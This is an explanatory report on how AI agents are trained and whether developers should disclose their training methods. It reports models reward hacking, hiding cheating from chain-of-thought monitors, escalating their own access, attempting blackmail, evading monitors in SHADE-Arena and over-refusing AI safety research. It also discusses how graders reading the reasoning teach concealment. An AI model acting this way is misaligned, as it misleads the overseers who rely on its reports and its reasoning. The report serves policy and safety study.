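# Disclosing How AI Agents Are Trained: Transparency Duties and the Case for Withholding Methods

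## How AI agents are trained and what a disclosure can contain

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, searching documents or clicking through a website. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Xiaomi train agents by repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its behaviour scores well. The European Union and some US states now require developers to document or describe parts of that work. Some researchers and developers want to keep the details private because others could use them to build dangerous systems.

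### From text prediction to agents

Training starts with text. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of material, adjusting it each time to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it trained the larger of two models on 30 trillion tokens of text, images and audio at this stage.

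A raw model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 that raw models mostly behave like autocomplete. Such a model may answer a question with another question.

Post-training covers everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert described three stages to Lee. In instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model still predicts the next token, but on examples of questions with good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers, and training makes the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning comes last and uses tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Developers have since followed this order less strictly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers,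 2026) traces the published recipes from 2022 onwards. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025 with the R1 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging them into one.

Reinforcement learning produces an agent when the tasks take many steps. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model, contrasts training on single answers with agentic training, in which the model has to plan, act and adapt to feedback over many turns. Agentic training requires an environment, which Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe as the set of actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. An environment can be a copy of a software project or a working imitation of Excel or Airbnb.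 Each task in it has an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that runs the software's tests, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person.

Xiaomi turned scores into training updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass and a pass earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore look for tasks of the right difficulty, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success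 in 64 or 128 attempts.

Training reinforces a trick as readily as a real solution if the trick earns a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an example from Xiaomi, a model given the task of repairing a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix there.

### Why developers guard the last stage

Post-training was already secretive in 2024, as Lee's co-host Dean Ball remarked in the same interview, partly because much of the recent progress comes from it. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm of industry analysts, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning drove 18 months of gains. Xiaomi itself reports that its larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over a reinforcement learning run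 that cost $2.6 million. That figure covers the computing for attempts, grading and updates, but not the work of building the environments.

That work is expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. They also cite a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Two founders of environment companies told them that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The difference is roughly what buyers pay to keep rivals from getting the same material. Some developers build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

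Besides the commercial motive, concern about misuse is a reason to withhold training materials, since those that make an agent good at finding security flaws could do the same for somebody else's agent. Companies differ in what they disclose, however. Xiaomi published its settings and a set of environments, and Microsoft AI (2026) presented the technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as a way to share technical details and lessons.

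### One training run at five levels of detail

Suppose a company trains an agent, Larch, to repair software. It could disclose anything from a one-line description of the training run to the complete training setup, and the options in between differ considerably in how much they reveal.

Level 1 is one sentence: "We trained Larch with reinforcement learning on coding tasks." An outsider learns that scores shaped the agent, so reward hacking is worth checking for. The outsider still doesn't know whether the tasks included attacks on software, what did the scoring, or whether anyone looked for cheating. A rival learns almost nothing, because published training recipes have included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks since 2024.

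Level 2 is a general account of the stages. Larch learned to predict text, then trained on examples of finished repairs, then on human preferences (including when to refuse a request), and finally went through a long run of reinforcement learning in simulated software projects. The order matters for safety because the refusal training came before the final run, so a refusal test done before that run is weak evidence about the finished agent.

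An attacker can do little with an outline like this, but a capable rival may pick up an idea. For example, Lambert and Timbers trace the technique of merging specialists to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model of January 2026. By June, DeepSeek and the makers of Nemotron 3 Ultra had each scaled it up to ten or more specialists. The episode is better evidence of how quickly methods spread than of what a rival could do with an outline alone, because Xiaomi had published much more than an outline.

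Level 3 adds the categories of environments and graders and the share of each. For Larch, 70% of tasks were software repair, 15% office software, 10% web research and 5% the reproduction of known security flaws. Programs scored the repair and security tasks, and a second model scored the rest. Xiaomi published a real list of this kind: 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following long contexts.

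An outsider learns from Larch's list that the agent practised on security flaws and needs testing for hacking skill, and that a quarter of the tasks depended on a model's judgement, which an agent might learn to exploit. The list is a poor guide to what the agent cannot do, because training on one kind of task can improve performance on others. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, training on coding environments also improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic tasks. A rival learns where the company put its effort, which some developers try to hide by building in-house. An attacker learns that Larch may be worth misusing, but gets nothing to train with.

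Level 4 describes the reward design and the settings. Larch makes 16 attempts at each task. A passing attempt earns 1 point, multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1, with a deduction for excessive length. A monitor reads each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and cuts the reward to zero if it finds cheating. The company also gives the learning rate, the batch size and the limit on the number of turns.

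This level of detail lets an outsider work out what the training encouraged. Ignoring the quality score and the length deduction, suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass but one of the four copied a leaked answer. If nobody catches it, the copy gets +0.75 like the other passes, and training reinforces copying. If the monitor sets the copy's reward to zero, the average reward falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, so the copy gets −0.19 and each honest pass gets +0.81. Xiaomi applied a correction of this kind during training and logged confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts throughout the run.

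The outsider also learns that Larch's reward depended on its written reasoning. An agent trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone who later monitors it. The company could disclose at level 1 that the reward depended on the reasoning, without giving any of the settings.

A level 4 disclosure can spare a rival failed experiments. Xiaomi's larger model consists of many sub-networks, and a component called the router decides which of them handle each token. When Xiaomi let the router change during reinforcement learning, the share of nearly idle sub-networks at one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Xiaomi solved the problem by freezing the router. A competitor that reads this can avoid repeating the failed run on a trillion-parameter model. An attacker with computing power and a suitable base model could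 save time in the same way, though both the competitor and the attacker would still have to build the training tasks.

Level 5 is the code and the environments: the training program, simulated projects, tests and marking schemes. Together with the data for the earlier stages, it forms a full training recipe, which is enough for another team to repeat the training. Outsiders no longer have to trust the company's claims about its graders, because they can run them, look for tests that reject correct repairs, and search for leaked answers. Such checks are worthwhile because developers can miss flaws in their own environments. Before training, Xiaomi had an agent attack the environments it had built, and the agent found many exploits that the developers had missed.

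Level 5 is also the only level that includes working components. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the company Prime Intellect, describes environments as installable Python modules that developers can test and version separately from the training program. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a paper on building very large numbers of coding environments, an open model's score on a multilingual coding benchmark rose from about 32% to a peak of 42% after reinforcement learning in such environments.

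Xiaomi's release shows the same effect in a more sensitive field. It includes about 7,000 tasks with their graders. Roughly 1,000 of the tasks involve reproducing security vulnerabilities, a skill that Xiaomi describes as the basis of offensive security work. Xiaomi first trained a small open model on data generated by its larger models, which raised the small model's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on the released tasks then raised it to 47.0. The test uses the same kind of task as the training, so the gain probably overstates any improvement in general hacking ability.

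### Who might receive it

There are four possible recipients. The public is the widest, and it includes rivals and attackers. A developer cannot take a publication back.

Downstream providers, the companies that build products on another company's model, need to know what the model can do and where it fails. Some of them also compete with that company. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its own users' data into training tasks.

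Regulators can receive documents that never become public, as EU rules and California's SB 53 provide for some safety reports.

Outside reviewers under confidentiality are specialists who get access from the developer on agreed terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their work as checking developers' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers work inside the developer's offices with access like an employee's. That access could extend to the training environments, with limits on what reviewers may take away. As a small precedent, in March 2026 a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own agents.

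A confidential review leaves open how much to tell the public. The same paper lists four options: nothing, only a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. For example, a reviewer could read all of Larch's code while the public gets a paragraph.

How much detail to disclose and whom to give it to are therefore separate choices, and most disputes about disclosure concern the combination of the two. A researcher who calls for openness about training may want the environment shares published, while a developer who refuses may be thinking of code on the open web, so the two may not actually disagree. Several proposals treat the choices together. For models that developers use in-house, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose giving summaries to the public and sensitive detail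 to regulators and trusted third parties. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, places four arrangements for safety research on one scale: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted third parties, and delayed release. Delay adds a third choice, when to disclose, since a reward design that is too sensitive to publish this year may be common knowledge the next. The hard cases lie between the extremes, such as giving Larch's reward design to a regulator, or its environment shares to a customer that also trains models.

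## What outsiders can learn from knowing how a model was trained

People outside a company want training information to predict how a model will behave, check the developer's safety claims, find the cause of an incident, and give lawmakers evidence. These purposes require very different amounts of detail. A list of environment categories is enough to start predicting behavior, while an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a customer's files may need the code.

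### Predicting behaviour

Tests have become a less dependable way to learn how a model behaves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Information about how a model was trained is a separate source of evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model acts during tests.

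How well training details predict a behaviour depends on where the behaviour comes from. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview lists several origins of bad behaviour. An agent may learn during reinforcement learning to write the expected test result straight into its code, and then do the same for customers. An outsider who knows the environments and graders (levels 3 and 4) could suspect that in advance. Other problems come from the text a model first learned to predict, or from an imbalance among thousands of examples that each look harmless. Anthropic blames the initial text for the blackmail that Claude models have attempted in some situations, and outsiders could not have predicted it from a list of environments.

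Even developers, who know every detail of how a model was trained, predict poorly how it will behave. Anthropic's staff saw Mythos Preview reward hack during training and escalate its own access when something blocked it. They still deployed it inside the company without knowing how much risk it posed because, as Anthropic wrote in the system card, "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use". Similarly, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model OpenAI trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

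Outsiders should expect training information to help them decide what to test, and not much more. Levels 2 and 3 are enough for that. For example, after the early problems with Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that penalise an agent for gaining privileges without permission or for destroying things while cleaning up. An evaluator who knows this will test the model in situations that look different from those environments, since good behaviour in a familiar situation may show only that the model learned that situation.

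### Checking a developer's safety claims

Many claims about a model's safety depend on how it was trained. A good score on an honesty test means little if the developer trained the model on that test. Anthropic therefore states that it filters public safety tests out of its training data, did not build near-copies of its alignment tests to train on, and does not train directly against the systems that monitor its models.

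Each of these claims takes one sentence, so a developer can state them at level 1 or 2. Checking them requires level 5 access or something close to it, because somebody has to look at the data and at what the graders received. The difference matters because a developer can be wrong without knowing it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found when they looked at whether their graders could read a model's reasoning.

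### When graders can read the reasoning

Most current agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act. Developers search this text for signs of bad intent, which can be easy to find. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to cheat on a task often wrote something as plain as "Let's hack".

As the Larch example suggested, a grader that sees the model's reasoning could teach the model to make that reasoning look innocent. Suppose that 4 of Larch's 16 attempts at a task pass, all by writing the expected test result into the code. Two spell out this plan in their reasoning and two don't. If the grader sees only the code and misses the trick, all four get an advantage of +0.75. Training then reinforces cheating, but equally whether or not the reasoning reveals it, so a monitor that later reads the reasoning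 can still catch the cases where the plan is spelled out.

If the grader reads the reasoning and gives zero to the two attempts that admit the trick, the average reward falls to 0.125. The attempts that cheat silently then score 0.875 above average and those that admit it score 0.125 below, so Larch learns to cheat without writing it down.

When OpenAI researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on reasoning. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also acknowledges a worry across the industry that readable reasoning may be fragile to changes in training procedure and data.

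#### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic has disclosed exposure of this kind several times. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, traces the history. The exposure in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in a 2025 pilot risk report, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure. According to Redwood, a later error in training Claude Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

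The largest case is in the Mythos Preview document of April 2026. A technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic says the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. Redwood later applied the figure to all three models, which goes further than Anthropic's text.

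OpenAI then published a post about accidentally grading its own models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure, ran it over past training runs, and found graders that had read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood's specialists, judging from the outside, had earlier drawn the wrong conclusion. Their previous article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, partly because its models wrote so openly about misbehaving.

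The 8% and 1.5% figures do not allow a fair comparison between the two companies, because Redwood could not tell whether OpenAI's percentage covered all of reinforcement learning or only part of it, and neither percentage gives the absolute amount of training.

As of September 2026, OpenAI says its automated graders do not see the reasoning. That month it also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Either measure is better than finding errors by scanning old runs, though Anthropic also had a practice of not training on reasoning when its error went unnoticed.

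#### How much harm the exposure did

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much a model changes when graders can see its reasoning during training. OpenAI offered evidence that the effect was small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors can read the model stayed about level through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

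Redwood's reviewer mostly accepted this, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would be about 15 in every million (the review prints a figure ten times higher). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so few cases, yet the model might learn from them to stop mentioning the wish.

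Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which it keeps private for commercial reasons. Redwood guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens. Even a tiny fraction of that might exceed all the training in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI replies that it ran its own experiments, all but one with more affected samples than any released model, and saw no important change in the properties it measured. It did not measure rare admissions of bad motives, which are what Redwood worries about.

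Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one of its tests, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance in mathematics, so the model was probably not using the words as a private code. A less reassuring result comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not claim that the exposure caused the rise, which could simply reflect a more capable model.

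Other research suggests that models are bad at controlling their reasoning anyway. Researchers at three universities and OpenAI told models to follow rules while reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The Decoder reported in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the 13 or more models in the study stayed below 10%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%. This is good evidence that a model cannot easily censor itself on request, but weaker evidence about the accident, because training can remove a habit without teaching the model general self-control.

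Even if a developer never used graders to score a model's reasoning, that reasoning could still be guarded. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a model can inherit guarded reasoning from a predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its models are linked in this way to earlier ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons.

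#### The detail this case requires

As with Larch, a level 1 sentence is enough to disclose whether graders saw the reasoning. Anthropic also published the areas affected, which belong at level 3. An evaluator who knows them has reason to be more suspicious of the reasoning in office tasks than in, say, software repair. Judging the harm requires knowing the amount of training, a level 4 setting that would interest a rival.

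Confirming the answer requires level 5 access, but only briefly. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of seeing at least one is above 99.9%. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so this sample would probably have missed the earlier fault in Opus 4.6. Redwood also suggests altering only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes.

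Whether the exposure happened also matters more for some companies than for others. OpenAI counts monitoring as one of its four layers of protection, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) ties good monitoring to how openly a model's reasoning reveals its intentions. Anthropic relies on written reasoning much less in its risk assessment, and says reading it is not a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. An outsider needs to know both whether the exposure happened and how much the developer's safety argument relies on the reasoning.

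### Tracing the cause of an incident

Working back from a model's bad behaviour to its cause requires more detail about training than any other purpose. Anthropic's models, for instance, were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between sets of training examples on safe conduct by agents, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They showed that the style caused the refusals and then corrected the balance.

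A level 3 disclosure would have listed those examples under a reassuring heading about safety. Finding the fault required the examples themselves and the ability to experiment on the model. Even with both, some causes are slow to find. Anthropic, for example, spent several months developing a remedy for blackmail. An outside investigator would need level 5 material, and probably conversations with the people who made it.

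Investigators also need to know which training conditions applied at which time. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training systems after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, so a model trained in June and one trained in October learned under different conditions. A dated record of changes and known errors would help, and most of it would be of little use to an attacker. The public mainly needs to know the cause and whether it affects other models. Anthropic provided this in a single sentence connecting one error to three models.

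### Evidence for lawmakers

Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some of the evidence in their report comes from developers. Companies' own security analyses indicate that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, and several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders would know much less about either risk if the companies had not disclosed this information.

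Training facts are in the same position, and lawmakers mostly need them at level 2 or 3. It's more important that every developer answers the same questions. Voluntary disclosure gives a skewed picture, because a company that searches its old runs and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that never searched. From what companies have disclosed so far, a lawmaker might conclude, without good reason, that only Anthropic and OpenAI have let graders read the reasoning.

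*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, favours transparency but accepts limits on it, because some disclosures would weaken security or give away trade secrets. The report also says that disclosure alone doesn't secure redress. A business that loses its files to a faulty agent may learn from a published document that the agent was trained on badly designed tasks, but the document won't restore the files or compensate the business. For that the business needs a contract, a court or a regulator with the power to act, although the document could be useful evidence in each case.

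### A public summary and a confidential file

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to reconcile these purposes with the limits, proposing a split between public summaries and confidential detail. They consider models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can also use them. They propose questions in four categories, and for each they set out the risks of answering and a way to reduce them.

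| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Risks the authors concede | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; benchmark scores; share of computing that internal models use | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up; frequent testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; give normalised figures |
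| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Reveals private workflows; attracts public or regulatory scrutiny | Describe uses broadly in public; give pipeline details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and monitorability | Exposes weaknesses; damages reputation | Publish general or redacted accounts; share documents through secure channels |
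| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Damages reputation; discourages self-scrutiny; lets firms point to weaker rivals | Publish summaries; keep detailed reviews confidential |

The authors want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of internal models changes significantly. They also distinguish information about how a developer shapes a model's behaviour, which generally reveals no specific vulnerability, from details of a particular monitor or filter, which could help somebody evade it. By that logic, developers should state in the public summary whether graders read the model's reasoning.

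Yet none of their questions covers exposure. The closest ones cover the share of pipeline changes that a human expert reviews and the monitorability score. OpenAI's monitorability measure stayed about level, so a developer in its position could have answered every question in the table truthfully without mentioning the accident. Adding a question about exposure would take little effort.

Redwood's review of OpenAI suggests that a public summary and a confidential file for regulators may not satisfy someone who distrusts the company. The reviewer judged the same evidence by three standards. A reader who assumes that the missing facts are favourable will find OpenAI's post very reasonable, and one who relies only on what OpenAI showed will find it somewhat weaker. For a reader who assumes that the company picked its evidence to persuade, the reviewer found the post "absolutely not convincing",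 even after OpenAI had shared a draft, answered the most important questions and added the answers to the text.

The third reader, a sceptical member of the public, learns less from a summary than from OpenAI's post. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may find a report hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They reply that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That works only if someone can later discover the truth, and in this case OpenAI itself needed a purpose-built detection system to do so.

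Redactions make the problem worse. In a footnote to its sentence about the other two affected models, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. Readers cannot tell whether the removed text is trivial. Anthropic gives the full version to an internal team and some outside reviewers and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate, which helps if the public hears their answer.

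The terms that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, go further in that direction. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish a report on training incentives that assesses several claims, including that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

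thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers nonetheless find the conditions unacceptable, and argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Having a regulator or reviewer read the company's file probably works for people who doubt the company's competence but trust whoever reads it. It won't work for people who doubt the company's honesty unless the reviewer is free to publish bad news and describe what the company kept back. The reviewer can do this without revealing the reward settings to the public.

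## The case for withholding agent-training methods

A developer can defend keeping its training methods private by arguing that publication lowers the cost of training a capable agent, because other teams can skip the experiments that failed. Those teams can use the methods for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for example, needs only scores, so a team can apply it to any task a grader can score, including repairing a program or breaking into one. Publication is also irreversible, while a developer that withholds a method can still publish it later.

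All of this is plausible, but it justifies secrecy only if withholding also delays the people who would do harm for long enough to matter, and hinders them more than it hinders the people defending against them.

### Dangerous details and dangerous ideas

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogues such risks but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness.

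A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can work out alone. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create this hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

Larch, the imaginary software-repair agent, could create all of these. Its security tasks and graders (level 5) are data, and the outline of its training stages (level 2) is an idea. If the company reported a high hacking score and also disclosed that 5% of the tasks reproduced known security flaws (level 3), it would draw attention to a kind of training that works.

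Redaction can remove data from a document, but it does little to protect ideas, because the finished product already shows that it can be built. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

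Withholding a method can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a company published every environment category except one, rivals and attackers would know where to look. A fixed rule, such as never publishing reward settings for any kind of task, reveals less than deciding case by case.

### Three motives for secrecy

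Developers tend to merge three motives that call for different kinds of secrecy: preventing misuse, slowing a race and keeping a commercial lead. Bostrom's categories help to separate them. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens someone who means harm, and a competitiveness hazard arises when it strengthens a competitor, who may intend no harm. The loss of a firm's intellectual property is a special case of the second.

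| Motive | Who should not get the method | What to withhold | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Attackers who could apply it but not invent it | Environments and graders for dangerous skills, and the settings that make them work | When anyone can download a model with the same skill, or when defences are in place |
| Slowing a race | Capable rivals, including foreign ones | Anything that speeds up progress in general | When rivals have caught up, or when they agree on a pace |
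| Keeping a commercial lead | Competitors | Anything a competitor would pay for | When the method stops earning money |

All three motives apply to Larch's security environments, which a hacker, a hostile state and a competitor would each want. Only some of them apply to more ordinary material. Larch's graders for spreadsheet work would help a competitor a great deal but a hacker hardly at all, so a company that withholds them is protecting its business. Xiaomi's discovery that it had to freeze the router is useful to anyone who trains a very large model of that type. That is a reason to withhold it for someone worried about a race, but not for someone worried only about hackers, since few hackers train trillion-parameter models.

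None of the motives in the table explains withholding whether graders read Larch's reasoning, since the answer would barely help a hacker or a rival. When a company withholds a safety-relevant training fact, the better explanation may be what Bostrom's typology calls an embarrassment hazard. The risk of misuse is also not a reason to refuse the file to a regulator or reviewer who can keep it secure.

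Secrecy alone is a weak way to slow a race. Bostrom, writing about military research, supposes that secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, and that a country may be unable to hide much more than one generation of weapons. In that case, inventing faster doesn't lengthen the lead and only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might then advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead. An AI company that hides its methods while training as fast as it can follows at most half of this strategy, because it doesn't limit its pace.

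### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial secrecy was futile.

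Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on who could use the knowledge. It makes little difference to an attacker who would have discovered the method anyway, or to one who couldn't apply it. It matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to find it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. An insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it, while code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. Trained weights help anyone who cannot afford the training. Publishing Larch's reward design (level 4) would therefore mostly help companies and well-funded states, while publishing its environments (level 5) could help a small criminal group with rented computers and an open model.

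Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the familiar excuse that holding back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing, since nobody would hold back if everyone thought this way. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

How well defenders can respond depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how quickly it can spread. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, but social habits are much harder to change. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot simply stop recognising one another by voice. Because much misuse of AI exploits such habits, the paper tentatively concludes that publication will, on balance, damage security in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth,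 and presents its framework as only one input to a decision.

Hacking agents are more like the software case than the fake voice is. Their targets are programs that somebody can patch, and a defender can train the same kind of agent to search its own code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint, by contrast, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Patching takes time, however, and AI has made the delay more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix normally helps defenders, but here it could also help attackers until users received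 it.

Openness has also helped defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls that overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

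Hugging Face used a finished model and didn't need to know how Z.ai had trained it. Most defenders are in the same position, since hospitals and browser makers have little use for training details such as learning rates. A developer can give them a capable agent and keep its security training environments private. This seems to be the best argument for withholding details about how dangerous skills are trained, but it doesn't justify withholding the rest of the training method.

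### What followed DeepSeek's R1 report

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was something like a test of the first step in the argument for secrecy, that a published method makes the next agent cheaper. R1 is a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and DeepSeek published a report on how it trained the model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, retraces that report. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, using simple rules to score the accuracy and format of each answer. It avoided using a trained model as the grader because it had found that such graders may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. The result was R1-Zero. DeepSeek then added a small amount of human-designed data to fix the form of the output and improve performance, in a four-stage process that produced R1. The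 report also described two approaches that failed early on and explained why DeepSeek dropped them, and this kind of detail saves a rival some expense.

Other teams began copying quickly. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists the main efforts:

- Open-R1, from Hugging Face, set out to reproduce the whole process and to share its code and datasets.
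- SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried the R1-Zero approach on small models.
- TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, aimed for a low-cost version with a lightweight setup.
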